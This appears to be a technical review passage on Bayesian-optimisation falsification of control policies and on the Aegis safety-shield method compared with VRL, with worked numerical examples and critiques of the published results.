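Newer solvers and computers would shorten the times VRL measured in 2019 but would not change the number of coefficients, which for the platoon is 152 times as large at degree 8 as at degree 4. More recent gains have come mainly from replacing the verifier, as Vertovec and colleagues did with bound propagation, or from using the structure of the plant, as Alavi and colleagues did with monotone systems. A pendulum or a cart lacks such structure, so for such plants Seshia's condition becomes harder to meet with each added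 variable.

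## Bayesian optimisation as a search for counterexamples

All the verifiers described so far need equations for the plant. Often an engineer has only a simulator, a large program that combines physics, sensors and control code in a way no solver can analyse. The engineer can still run individual cases and look for one that fails, a search known as falsification. *D4+* (2025), a paper on dangerous driving manoeuvres, points out that finding a counterexample may be easier than proving safety. But simulations can be slow, so the search should use as few as possible. Bayesian optimisation uses the results of past runs to choose the next one.

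### Turning safety into a margin

If each run only passes or fails, a pass doesn't show where to look next. Engineers therefore replace the safety property with a margin, a number that falls as a run gets closer to a violation and is negative if the run is unsafe. For a pendulum that must stay within 30° of upright, the margin is 30° minus the largest angle the pendulum reaches. The search minimises the margin over everything uncertain, such as the starting state, the disturbances and the friction in a joint, and any run with a negative margin is a counterexample.

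Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, combine requirements with two rules. If both must hold, the margin is the smaller of the two. If either is enough, it is the larger. Their example is a quadcopter that must fly below 3 metres when its battery is below 30%. With battery level b and height h, the margin is:

max(b − 0.3, 3 − h)

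At b = 0.2 and h = 2.5, the margin is 0.5. At h = 3.4, the quadcopter is 0.4 metres too high, but the margin is −0.1 because the rule takes the larger of −0.1 and −0.4. If b were in percentage points, the same flight would have a margin of −0.4. The choice of units therefore affects which failures the search ranks as worst.

Bayesian optimisation is one of several ways to minimise a margin. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists it among the strategies in current falsification tools, alongside automata learning and tree search. The paper uses a language model to search for counterexamples and gives it feedback in numbers and words.

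### Predicting the result of an untried run

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far, usually a Gaussian process. For every untried point, the model gives a normal distribution, whose mean is the predicted margin and whose standard deviation measures the uncertainty. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the margins at two points are correlated. The kernel that Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta use in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021) is:

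κ(p, q) = exp(−|p − q|²)

Before any trials, their model predicts a margin of zero everywhere. Suppose there is one parameter, and a first trial at p = 0 gives a margin of 0.5. The prediction at any other point is then 0.5κ, with a standard deviation of √(1 − κ²). At a distance of 0.2, the prediction is 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.28. At a distance of 1, it is 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.93. Much further away, the trial has almost no effect on the prediction.

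An acquisition rule then scores the untried points. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta use expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a trial at p would lower the smallest margin so far, f*:

EI(p) = E[max(0, f* − f(p))]

If the model predicts a mean of m and a standard deviation of σ at p, this equals:

EI(p) = (f* − m)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (f* − m)/σ

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is its density at z. Suppose the smallest margin so far is 0.3, and there are two candidates for the next trial:

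| Point | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | z | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.054 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.079 |

The rule chooses B, even though A has the lower predicted margin. B has about an 11% chance of being a counterexample, while A has practically none. After simulating B, the optimiser updates the model and chooses again, until it runs out of trials or the expected improvement is close to zero.

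With the plant x′ = 1.2x + u + d and the unsafe controller u = −0.29x, only about one random trial in 3,600 finds a failure. The margin is the smaller of 1 − 0.91x − d and 1 + 0.91x + d. It is 1 at x = 0 and d = 0, and 0.13 at x = 0.9 and d = 0.05. Random testing records both trials as passes, but a model of the margin can capture the downward slope after a few trials and direct the search to x = 1 and d = 0.1, where the margin is −0.01.

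### Why more parameters make the search harder

Suppose each parameter ranges from 0 to 1, and the first trial sets every parameter to 0.5. Under the kernel above, the correlation between the margin at that point and the margin at any corner of the space is exp(−n/4), where n is the number of parameters. This is 0.78 for one parameter, 0.08 for ten, and about 10⁻¹¹ for a hundred. With ten parameters, the trial therefore gives very little information about any of the 1,024 corners.

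A longer-range kernel would spread the information further, but it relies on the margin changing slowly, so the model could give too low a probability to a narrow region of failure. More trials also help, though the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of their number. Choosing the next trial is itself an optimisation problem over all the parameters.

Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless had some success with 100 parameters. They simulated a car that starts 5 metres from an obstacle at 3 metres per second. Its sensor takes a reading at each of 100 time steps, and each reading is a separate parameter that can place the obstacle anywhere from 4.5 to 5.5 metres along the road. With 250 simulations, Bayesian optimisation over all 100 readings found the most collisions. Compressing the readings into fewer parameters, a common way to handle large problems, found fewer, and random sampling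 found the fewest.

This problem was probably easier than its size suggests. Collisions weren't especially rare, since random sampling also found them, and any reading that places the obstacle too far away tends to delay braking. A failure that required a particular combination of high and low readings would be much harder to find.

### A separate model for each requirement

Taking the smaller or larger of two margins can put a sharp corner in an otherwise smooth function, and the usual kernels assume smoothness. Ghosh and colleagues therefore fit a separate Gaussian process to each requirement's margin. From each one they calculate a pessimistic margin, which is the prediction minus a multiple of its standard deviation. They then combine these pessimistic margins, again by taking the smaller or larger, and simulate the point where the combined margin is lowest.

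They tested the idea by minimising the larger of sin w + 0.65 and cos w + 0.65 for w between 0 and 10. This function is negative on less than 2% of the range. In all 15 attempts, the search with separate models settled on the minimum in about five steps. With a single model it took more than 35 steps, and in five attempts it never found the minimum.

One of the other tests used a simulated car that had to climb a hill, with five uncertain quantities such as its starting position and engine power. For one controller, the worst margin after 200 simulations averaged −0.54 with separate models, −0.39 with a single model and −0.04 with random sampling. Although its worst failure was more severe, the single model found fewer failures than random sampling. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the single model's estimates were so far from the true margin that its suggestions were worse than random ones.

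### What an optimiser cannot show

An optimiser can fail to find a counterexample, but unlike a solver, it cannot prove that none exists. With u = −0.31x, the plant in our example is safe, and its lowest margin is 0.01. A solver can prove from the equations that the margin is never lower. An optimiser with only a simulator might also find the value 0.01, but it could not rule out a narrow dip below zero between the points it tried.

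However, the optimiser's counterexamples are reliable. Each is a simulated run that ends in a violation, so a CEGIS loop can safely use it to reject a candidate.

Ghosh and colleagues prove a guarantee close to verification. If the combined pessimistic margin is positive everywhere, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system is safe in every case, for a δ the engineer chooses. The guarantee holds only if the multiple of the standard deviation is large enough, and calculating that multiple requires an upper bound on the norm of each margin function. Roughly, this norm is large when a function changes abruptly relative to the smoothness encoded in the kernel.

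The engineer has to supply that limit, but *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports no known way to derive one from typical engineering knowledge. If the limit is too low, the model can rate a region as safe with high confidence even though it contains a failure. Showing that the pessimistic margin is positive everywhere also requires finding its lowest point, and the methods Ghosh and colleagues suggest, such as gradient descent from many random starting points, can miss it. Even when every condition holds, the theorem covers only runs of a fixed length.

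### Repairing a trained policy

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta use Bayesian optimisation to find a neural policy's failures and then retrain the policy to remove them. They allowed 200 simulations per search and repeated each search 20 times. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Supplement for Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, compare the average number of failures with those from other search methods:

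| Plant | Parameters searched | Bayesian optimisation | Grid search | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 80.1 | 11 | 2 |
| Lunar lander | 4 | 40.9 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Two-legged walker | 3 | 40.6 | 39 | 35.6 |
| Cart-pole | 7 | 174.4 | 159 | 123.7 |

The parameters were mostly starting positions and velocities. For the cart-pole, they also included the mass, the length of the pole and the strength of the push. Bayesian optimisation made a large difference for the pendulum and the lander, where only about 1% of random trials failed. The cart-pole's policy failed in 62% of random trials, so almost any search would have found a failure. The supplement also covers three walking robots with 9 to 12 parameters, but without a comparison, so those tests don't show how much of the advantage remains in larger searches.

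An ordinary optimiser would keep finding the same worst failure. To find others, the method locates the points around a failure where the margin returns to zero and removes the box between them from the search. In the example with u = −0.29x, the box around x = 1 and d = 0.1 runs from about 0.989 to 1 in x and from 0.09 to 0.1 in d. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta skip this step if the simulator changes the environment at random between runs, because the same parameters may then give a different result.

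The repair starts just before the first unsafe state in each failed run. From there, the method trains a second policy, whose reward includes the safety margin multiplied by ten. It then adjusts the original policy using only the corrected runs, by raising this ratio for each corrected command:

r = (probability under the original policy) / (probability under the second policy)

The incentive disappears once r reaches 1.2. This limit comes from proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that trained the original policy. If the second policy chooses a command with probability 0.5 and the original chooses it with probability 0.1, the update pushes the original's probability towards 0.6.

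Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta considered using the second policy as a shield instead. They decided against it because overriding the original policy would not train it to avoid the danger in more rewarding ways. Their update uses data only from the parts of the policy's behaviour that failed, but all states share the network's weights, so its commands in other situations can change too. The repaired policy therefore needs another search for counterexamples.

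They compared the repaired policies with policies trained from scratch on the original runs and the failures together, with a penalty for unsafe behaviour:

| Plant | Failures, trained from scratch | Failures, repaired | Training steps, from scratch | Training steps, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0 | 0 | 1 million | 230,000 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 89 | 1.8 million | 870,000 |
| Two-legged walker | 41 | 0 | 8 million | 2.82 million |
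| Lunar lander | 5 | 0 | 1.2 million | 420,000 |

The pendulum result is unclear because the paper's table gives 89 failures for the repaired policy, but its text says that the repaired policies had none after another 200 simulations. The other three results suggest that repair can remove the failures the search can find, with about a quarter to a third as much training. The repair figures leave out the training of the original policy, which already existed.

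There is less evidence about reward. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta say that the repaired policies do not differ significantly from the originals in reward. They support this by measuring the difference between the two policies' trajectories, which averaged 1.3 for the cart-pole and 11.2 for the walker. However, policies with similar trajectories can still earn different rewards. The paper plots reward for the original and second policies but gives no reward figures for the repaired ones.

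### Restoring the proof with a correction

A method published in 2024 for non-linear plants uses a control barrier function to define a learning problem with safety constraints. The learner produces a controller with few violations, and Bayesian optimisation finds failures that guide further training. A final compensation step corrects the controller's commands to recover the guarantee that the safety property holds.

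In the one-dimensional plant, the safe commands at x = 1 run from −0.8 to −0.3, so if the trained controller outputs −0.2, the correction adds −0.1. At x = 0.5, the same output is safe and needs no correction. If the correction always produces a safe command, the state can never leave the range from −1 to 1, even in cases the optimiser never tried.

The proof needs a valid barrier function and a sufficiently accurate model, so the original difficulty remains for a plant that exists only as a simulator. Bayesian optimisation should reduce the number of corrections needed by making the controller fail less often, but it contributes nothing to the proof.

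*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019) combines a learned controller with a barrier-function controller that keeps the plant safe while the learner explores during training. The paper tests this combination on an inverted pendulum and on a car following other cars.

### Adding a statistical bound

If a policy passes 200 independent random trials, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1.5% of the time. The same calculation doesn't apply to 200 trials chosen by an optimiser, because each choice depends on the earlier results. Passing a search that concentrates on likely failures may be more reassuring than passing random trials, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

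A simple remedy is to test the final controller on new random cases after the search ends. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) separates synthesis from validation in this way. Its bound on the probability of a violation holds however the controller was found, even if the optimisation was only approximate or the model fitted poorly.

For a test that allows no failures, the number of runs N must satisfy:

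(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β

Here ε is the failure rate to rule out, and β is the accepted chance that a controller with that failure rate passes the test. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with 99% confidence, the engineer needs 4,603 runs without a failure. The unsafe controller u = −0.29x fails in only 0.027% of random runs, so it would pass this test about 28% of the time. The bound would still be correct, because 0.027% is below 0.1%, but Bayesian optimisation could expose the fault in far fewer trials. The bound assumes that the test cases follow the same distribution as the cases that arise in use.

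*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) distinguishes a bound that holds with the stated confidence for any single state fixed in advance from one that covers all the states together. A state that an optimiser chooses using the data was not fixed in advance, so the engineer needs the second kind of bound or new data.

*Part-X* (2021) estimates probabilities as it searches. It divides the input space into regions, fits a Gaussian process to each, and splits only the regions it can't yet classify. It uses these models to estimate the total volume of the failing inputs. Its guarantees still depend on assumptions about the function, and its accuracy depends on the smallest region it may create.

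*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) relaxes earlier assumptions about noise. It uses samples to bound the measurement noise, including noise with occasional very large errors, and builds that bound into the model's confidence intervals. Its algorithm tunes a controller while avoiding unsafe trials, whereas falsification looks for them. The same treatment of noise might help falsification with noisy simulators, but the paper's proofs cover only tuning.

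### Tuning a verifier

Bayesian optimisation can also help a verifier that does produce proofs. When the verifier's bounds on a neural network are too loose, it must decide where to split the region and how precise to make the next calculation. Good choices can turn a timeout into a quick proof, but which choices are good depends on the problem.

Before REVEL, Anderson and other members of its team built a neural-network verifier that makes these decisions with a learned policy. They set the policy's parameters with Bayesian optimisation, running the verifier on training problems to find values that solved them quickly. Bayesian optimisation suits this problem because each trial is slow and there is no convenient formula for the running time. If the optimiser chooses poor values, the verifier takes longer or stops without a result, but any proof it completes is still valid. The threshold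 at which a shield intervenes also needs tuning, but a bad value there can let an unsafe command through.

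## Combining CEGIS with Bayesian optimisation to build shields

Aegis uses the two methods one after the other. CEGIS finds a linear fallback controller and proves it safe. Bayesian optimisation then sets how far the network's command may differ from the fallback's before the shield intervenes. Jieke Shi, Junda He, Zhou Yang, Đorđe Žikelić and David Lo first posted the method in 2024, and their 2025 revision tests it on eight simulated systems. Every shield has the same form:

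```
K = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ
if |c − K| > λ: return K
otherwise: return c
```

Here x₁ to xₙ are the state variables, c is the network's command and K is the fallback's command. Aegis has to fill in the coefficients θ and the threshold λ.

Shi and colleagues chose a linear template because it runs quickly and takes less time to synthesise than a polynomial certificate. Its maximal output admissible set is also easy to compute. They say a more complex controller would require a complete redesign of the synthesis procedure.

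### A linear model from a few queries

Aegis doesn't need the plant's equations. It only needs to be able to supply a state s and a command c and record the resulting rate of change, f(s, c). From these records it builds a linear model:

f(s, c) ≈ As + Bc

Aegis finds the entries of A by making two queries for each state variable, one with the variable raised by a tiny amount ε and one with it lowered by ε, and dividing the difference between the results by 2ε. For example, if raising a pendulum's angle by 0.001 gives an angular acceleration of 0.0098 and lowering it by 0.001 gives −0.0098, the entry is 0.0196/0.002 = 9.8. Aegis finds B by doing the same with the commands. A system with seven state variables and four commands needs only 22 queries.

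The model is most accurate near the point where Aegis fits it. That point should be an equilibrium, a state in which the system stays at rest, but engineers may not know the equilibrium in advance, so Aegis uses a random starting state instead. If a pendulum starts at 20° from upright, the model's value for gravity's pull near upright is about 6% too low, because the sine curve is less steep at 20° than at 0°. The model also leaves out the constant term needed for a fit away from equilibrium.

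To check the model, Shi and colleagues ran each system for 5,000 steps under the true and the inferred dynamics. The error averaged 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ across the systems, and 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ when they fitted the model at the equilibrium. They conclude that any harm to the shields is probably negligible. But if the systems settled as quickly as in their other tests, within about 25 steps, nearly all of the 5,000 steps were close to rest, where a linear model works best. A shield has to work near the safety limits, which such a run may never approach.

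### Finding the fallback controller

Aegis starts with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the linear controller that minimises this total cost on the linear model:

J = Σ (sᵀQs + cᵀRc)

The first term penalises distance from the desired state, and the second penalises large commands. The engineer chooses the weights Q and R.

For the one-dimensional plant x′ = 1.2x + u, without its disturbance and with Q = 1, the regulator is about u = −0.79x when R = 1. Lowering R to 0.5 penalises large commands less and changes the regulator to about u = −0.91x. The plant's commands must stay between −0.8 and 0.8, so at x = 1 the first regulator is just within the limit and the second exceeds it. The cost function doesn't include these limits, so an optimal regulator can still be unsafe.

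Aegis computes the regulator's maximal output admissible set, which is the set of starting states from which the system always stays within its limits, and treats every starting state outside it as a counterexample. When all the limits are linear, the set is convex, so it contains a box of starting states if it contains the box's corners. This means checking four corners for a pendulum, which has two state variables, and 128 for a system with seven.

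Aegis refines the controller by simulating the linear model from each counterexample. At every step, it shifts the coefficients slightly in two opposite directions, compares the rewards for the resulting commands, and moves the coefficients in the direction that gave the higher reward. The reward comes from the network's training environment, which normally penalises unsafe states. Aegis then recomputes the set and repeats the process until the set contains every starting state.

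VRL instead trains its fallback program to imitate the network. Shi and colleagues object that the network may be unsafe, so a fallback that imitates it can learn to issue unsafe commands. The drawback of not imitating the network is that Aegis's shield compares the network's command directly with the fallback's, so it depends more than VRL's shield does on the two being similar. If the fallback steers differently, Aegis must either intervene more often or use a larger threshold.

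Aegis also looks for a single linear controller that is safe from every starting state, so its loop can't succeed if no such controller exists. VRL, by contrast, can join several programs. Shi and colleagues call the Aegis loop "conditionally complete", meaning that it produces a verified controller if it converges and the set is computable each time, but nothing guarantees that it converges.

In the paper's pendulum example, the limits are 30° for the angle η and 30° per second for the angular velocity ω. These are the two controllers:

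| Controller | Formula |
|---|---|
| Initial regulator | −1.9018η + 0.9998ω |
| After refinement | −1.9126η + 0.9889ω |

The published numbers for this example are inconsistent. The paper gives the rate of change of η as 1.9027η − ω + c, and that of ω as η. From the starting corner η = ω = 20, the refined controller lowers η by only about 0.4 per unit of time, while ω rises by about 20. Angular velocity therefore passes its limit after about half a unit of time, although the paper describes this controller as verified.

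The coefficients make more sense if the two expressions give the next values of η and ω instead of their rates of change. Both controllers would then bring the pendulum almost to rest in two steps. But the initial regulator would also be safe, so the corner wouldn't be a counterexample and the refinement would be unnecessary. The mistake may be only in the write-up, and running the released code could settle this.

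### Choosing the threshold

A small threshold makes the shield intervene often, and a large one lets more unsafe commands through. Aegis tries different thresholds in simulation and looks for the λ that minimises this score:

log(V + 1) − V*/(I + 1)

V is the number of safety violations, I is the number of interventions, and V* is the number of necessary interventions, those that prevent a violation. The first term penalises violations, and the second rewards a high proportion of necessary interventions.

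No formula gives these counts, so each trial requires simulating the network with the shield. Aegis fits a Gaussian process to the scores and uses expected improvement to pick the next threshold λ. Because λ is a single number, the search avoids the difficulties Bayesian optimisation has with many parameters. The score is still hard to model because it depends on counts, so it can jump when a small change in λ adds or removes a violation.

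Shi and colleagues intend the score to eliminate violations and keep interventions to a minimum. A few invented results show that it can do neither:

| Threshold | Violations | Necessary interventions | All interventions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 99 | −0.20 |
| B | 1 | 99 | 99 | −0.30 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 9 | −0.90 |
| D | 0 | 99 | 99 | −0.99 |

Lower scores are better, so the optimiser would rank B above A, even though B let the system become unsafe. It would also rank D above C, although D intervened 11 times as often and neither intervened unnecessarily. With natural logarithms, a threshold with one violation can score better than one with none, but a threshold with two or more cannot. It would be safer to discard every threshold with a violation and then pick the remaining one with the fewest unnecessary interventions.

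In the pendulum example, the optimiser chose a threshold of about 0.22.

### Results against VRL

Shi and colleagues compared Aegis with VRL on eight systems. They ran each system 1,000 times from random starting states, for 5,000 steps per run. In the table, the first number in each pair is for VRL and the second for Aegis:

| System | Failures without shield | Synthesis (s) | Time overhead (s) | Memory (MB) | Interventions |
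|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 28 / 14 | 1.38 / 0.60 | 1.98 / 0.53 | 296 / 232 |
| Pendulum, 1 m | 41 | 439 / 85 | 2.07 / 0.71 | 4.05 / 0.76 | 50 / 45 |
| Pendulum, 1.5 m | 166 | 676 / 254 | 2.45 / 1.12 | 6.70 / 0.76 | 211 / 120 |
| Cart-pole, smaller network | 47 | 395 / 118 | 2.81 / 1.31 | 1.49 / 0.58 | 1,941 / 1,133 |
| Cart-pole, larger network | 96 | 503 / 222 | 1.93 / 1.48 | 1.48 / 0.79 | 826 / 690 |
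| Self-driving car, 2 m limit | 35 | 281 / 43 | 2.45 / 1.82 | 3.13 / 0.57 | 147 / 127 |
| Self-driving car, 1.5 m limit | 60 | 226 / 46 | 3.48 / 1.04 | 4.76 / 0.55 | 292 / 139 |
| 4-car platoon | 7 | 149 / 117 | 5.47 / 2.16 | 3.13 / 2.28 | 18 / 17 |
| Average | 79 | 337 / 112 | 2.76 / 1.28 | 3.34 / 0.85 | 473 / 313 |

Neither method's shields allowed any failures. Aegis built its shields three times as fast as the other method on average, and they used less time and memory on every system. Shi and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, and all the differences in time, memory and interventions were statistically significant.

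Aegis intervened less often than VRL, but the practical gain is modest. Each total covers five million commands, of which VRL overrode about 0.009% on average and Aegis about 0.006%. Most of the reduction came from the cart-pole with the smaller network, which accounts for 808 of the 1,278 interventions that Aegis avoided across all eight systems. On the shorter pendulum and the platoon, the two methods were almost equal. Aegis's interventions were also necessary more often, by 10.2% on average.

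The shield removed most of the networks' advantage in settling speed over the linear controllers. The networks alone took an average of 13.3 steps to reach a steady state, compared with 23.6 for the shielded networks and 25.1 for the linear controllers alone. Shi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and stability.

That slowdown is hard to reconcile with so few interventions. An extra 10.3 steps per run comes to 10,300 steps over 1,000 runs. If 313 interventions caused the whole delay, each would have added about 33 steps, more than the linear controller takes to settle from the start. The shields may have intervened more often in the settling tests than in the main experiments.

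The template's size explains only part of the result of the memory comparison. A pendulum shield has three constants, which take 24 bytes as 64-bit numbers, so most of the measured 0.76 megabytes must be used by the surrounding software. A compact implementation on a drone's processor could reduce the memory for either method.

Shi and colleagues also tried VRL with linear barrier certificates, but its synthesis did not converge. No linear certificate could have worked for a pendulum with limits on both sides, because the region where a linear function is at most zero extends forever in some direction and so always includes unsafe states. Aegis avoids this problem by combining many linear inequalities in its admissible set.

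### Which kind of scaling the tests measure

The paper's scalability claim is about network size. Shi and colleagues used networks with, by their count, 0.4, 0.7 and 7 million neurons. Aegis's synthesis time stayed fairly stable as the networks grew, while VRL's rose sharply.

They suggest that the constraint solver slows VRL down, but VRL's many queries to the network during synthesis are a more likely cause. The solver works on the synthesised program and the plant, neither of which contains the network. Aegis builds and refines its fallback without querying the network, which it uses only when searching for the threshold.

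The tests give little information about larger plants. The platoon, with seven inputs, was the largest system tested, and Aegis's relative saving in synthesis time was smallest there. Zhu and colleagues had already built VRL shields for plants with 16 and 18 variables. Aegis may cope with plants of that size, because with upper and lower limits on 16 variables its calculation adds at most 32 linear inequalities per time step, while a degree-4 certificate has 4,845 coefficients. However, it could still have to consider many time steps.

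Shi and colleagues compared Aegis only with VRL, a method from 2019. They excluded a newer method by Xiong and colleagues, which builds shields for systems with hundreds of dimensions, and a method that uses model-predictive control as the fallback, because both occasionally let unsafe commands through. Aegis let none through in the tests, but there is no proof that its shields never will.

### What the proof leaves out

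Aegis's proof covers the fallback controller when it drives the linear model by itself from a permitted starting state. The proof doesn't cover other states that the network may steer the plant into. Aegis chooses the threshold by simulation, so no proof covers the fallback and the threshold together.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the shields correct all unsafe commands and keep the systems safe at all times, but their experiments support a weaker claim. If a system has no failures in 1,000 random runs, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3% per run. For the platoon, that bound isn't much lower than the 0.7% failure rate of the network without a shield.

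If each of the ten repetitions tested a newly built shield for 1,000 runs, the shields failed less than about 0.03% of the time on average on each system, with the same confidence. This bound covers only runs of 5,000 steps in the simulated environment. In their work on probabilistic shields, Heck and colleagues mark safety values estimated by simulation as statistically imprecise, and the zeros for Aegis and VRL are also simulation estimates. VRL's shields also have a proof, at least within their model of the plant.

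Shi and colleagues tested two incomplete versions of Aegis to find out how much each stage contributes. One skips CEGIS and uses the initial regulator as the fallback. The other keeps the verified fallback but picks its thresholds at random. These are the averages over all eight systems:

| Version | Failures in 1,000 runs | Time overhead (s) | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 79 | – | – |
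| Full Aegis | 0 | 1.28 | 313 |
| Without CEGIS | 43 | 2.10 | 390 |
| Random thresholds | 117 | 3.99 | 642 |

Without CEGIS, the optimiser couldn't find thresholds that made up for an unsafe fallback. Shields with random thresholds failed more often than the networks alone, even though their fallback was verified.

According to Shi and colleagues, some random thresholds were too lenient and let unsafe commands through. This explains why the shields failed, but not why they did worse than no shield. With a very large threshold, the shield never intervenes, so the network fails as often as it would without one. With a threshold of zero, the fallback supplies every command, and its safety proof applies as long as the linear model is accurate. The average could reach 117 only if some thresholds in between caused failures that the network would have avoided.

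This can happen in a small invented plant whose state is two numbers, x and y. Both start between −0.4 and 0.4 and must stay between −1 and 1. The controller sends two commands, which become the next x and y. The fallback sends (2y, 0) and the network sends (0, 2x). Either one alone brings the plant to rest within two steps, and neither number exceeds 0.8 in magnitude.

Now suppose a shield intervenes when either command differs from the fallback's by more than 1. The plant starts at (0.4, 0), where the network sends (0, 0.8) and the fallback would send (0, 0). The difference is 0.8, so the shield lets the network's commands through. At the next state, (0, 0.8), the network sends (0, 0), which would bring the plant to rest. The fallback's commands are (1.6, 0), a difference of 1.6, so the shield intervenes and x jumps to 1.6.

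Both controllers were safe from every starting state, but the intervention caused the failure. The fallback is safe only from states where y is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the network had taken the plant outside that range. A rule that only compares commands can't detect this.

The ablation also makes it less clear what the timing figures measure. All three versions of the shield compute the same formula and comparison at every step, yet their time overheads range from 1.28 to 3.99 seconds. Shi and colleagues attribute the increase partly to unnecessary interventions, but returning K takes no more arithmetic than returning c. The measured time therefore probably includes other effects, so the formulas may not explain the whole difference between Aegis and VRL.

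### A threshold with a proof

For a linear model, an engineer can calculate which thresholds are safe. Shi and colleagues don't do this, and the calculations below are not in their paper.

The command sent to the plant equals K + w, where w is between −λ and λ when the shield lets the network's command through and zero when the shield intervenes. For any network, the shielded plant therefore moves exactly as it would if the fallback were in control and a disturbance of at most λ were added to its commands. If the fallback can tolerate every such disturbance, the shield is safe.

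Take the plant x′ = 1.2x + u + d with the fallback u = −0.5x. With the shield, the next state is:

x′ = 0.7x + w + d

The disturbance d is at most 0.1 in magnitude. If λ is 0.2, the largest next state from anywhere in the safe range is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1. The command is at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 in magnitude, within the limit of 0.8. Any threshold up to 0.2 is therefore provably safe.

With a threshold of 0.3, the network can push the state up by 0.3 at every step without triggering the shield. If the disturbance adds 0.1 each time, a plant that starts at zero moves through these states:

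| Step | State |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.876 |
| 4 | 1.013 |

The plant is unsafe after four steps, and the shield has never intervened. This requires the network and the disturbance to push in the same direction several times in a row, with nearly full force. Random test runs may never include such a sequence, so an optimiser that relies on them could accept 0.3.

The limit of 0.2 is exact. If the network and the disturbance always push as hard as possible in the same direction, the state approaches (λ + 0.1)/0.3, which is above 1 for any λ greater than 0.2. A smaller set of starting states wouldn't help, since the state exceeds 1 even when it starts at zero.

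However, the provable threshold is restrictive. At x = 0, it allows only commands between −0.2 and 0.2, a quarter of the safe range.

For the pendulum, a threshold chosen by simulation may be provably safe. If the expressions in the paper's example give the next values of η and ω, then under the refined controller the next angle is about −0.010η − 0.011ω + w, and the next ω is the current η. If both start within their limits and angles are in radians, a threshold of 0.22 keeps the next angle within about 13°, and any threshold up to about 0.51 keeps both values within 30°. This proof assumes that the linear model is exact.

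Control theorists have studied the general problem. Given a linear system and a set of outputs, Mulagaleti, Bemporad and Zanon (2021), in *Computation of Input Disturbance Sets for Constrained Output Reachability*, calculate a set of input disturbances whose outputs match the given set as closely as possible. They can also require the outputs to stay inside that set. If the fallback is treated as part of the system, this is close to calculating the threshold. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) describes earlier work on a stable linear system with disturbances from a set of adjustable size, which corresponds to λ in Aegis.

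An engineer could also replace Aegis's comparison with a rule like VRL's, which lets a command through only if it leads into a set of states where the fallback is proven safe. Aegis already computes such a set, and the rule would guarantee safety for a linear model without disturbance. The invented plant above would be safe because the shield would reject the network's first command. The shield would be slower, since it would have to check every inequality that defines the set instead of making a single comparison, but the arithmetic would still be linear.

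To account for a real disturbance and for errors in A and B, the engineer would need a robust version of the set that remains safe for every permitted value of both. *Computation of Maximal Admissible Robust Positive Invariant Sets for Linear Systems* (2024) addresses this combination. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly treated the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

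### Convex limits and nearly linear plants

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis works only when the safe states form a convex region, described by linear inequalities that must all hold. Limits on speed, acceleration and joint angles normally fit this description. If a drone may pass a pillar on either side, however, its safe region has a hole where the pillar stands, so it isn't convex.

They say that VRL has the same restriction, but this seems to confuse two kinds of convexity. VRL needs the search for its certificate's coefficients to be convex, but the region that the certificate describes can be non-convex. For example, the degree-2 inequality 1 − x² − y² ≤ 0 describes everything outside a round obstacle. *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time linear systems* may offer Aegis a way around the restriction, since it extends the calculation of maximal invariant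 sets to non-convex constraints.

The other acknowledged limit is that the plant must be close to linear. Shi and colleagues describe their eight test systems as non-linear, but say the method needs further study on a broader range of plants. VRL's polynomials have an advantage for strongly non-linear plants because VRL can include terms such as the Duffing oscillator's x³ in the proof, whereas Aegis would approximate that term with a straight line.

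### Since publication

*ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* has accepted the paper, and Shi and colleagues have released the code and experimental data. No independent replication, published reply or direct successor seems to have appeared by October 2026. Others could use the code to check the pendulum example and test the synthesised thresholds against a worst-case network instead of random runs.

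Shi and colleagues plan to extend Aegis to more complex inputs, such as images and video. This would be a large step because the current fallback is a weighted sum of state variables, and a camera image has no small set of such variables.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) takes a different approach to making shields permissive. An expert writes a shield whose safety conditions depend on the system's current information about its environment. As new measurements reduce the uncertainty, the shield allows more commands. The expert completes most of the safety analysis before deployment, so at each step the shield only has to update its estimates, evaluate a formula and, if necessary, run the fallback. In the paper's experiments, shielding added at most 15% to the running time during training. However, someone has to write the model and the specification, whereas Aegis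 builds its model and its fallback automatically.
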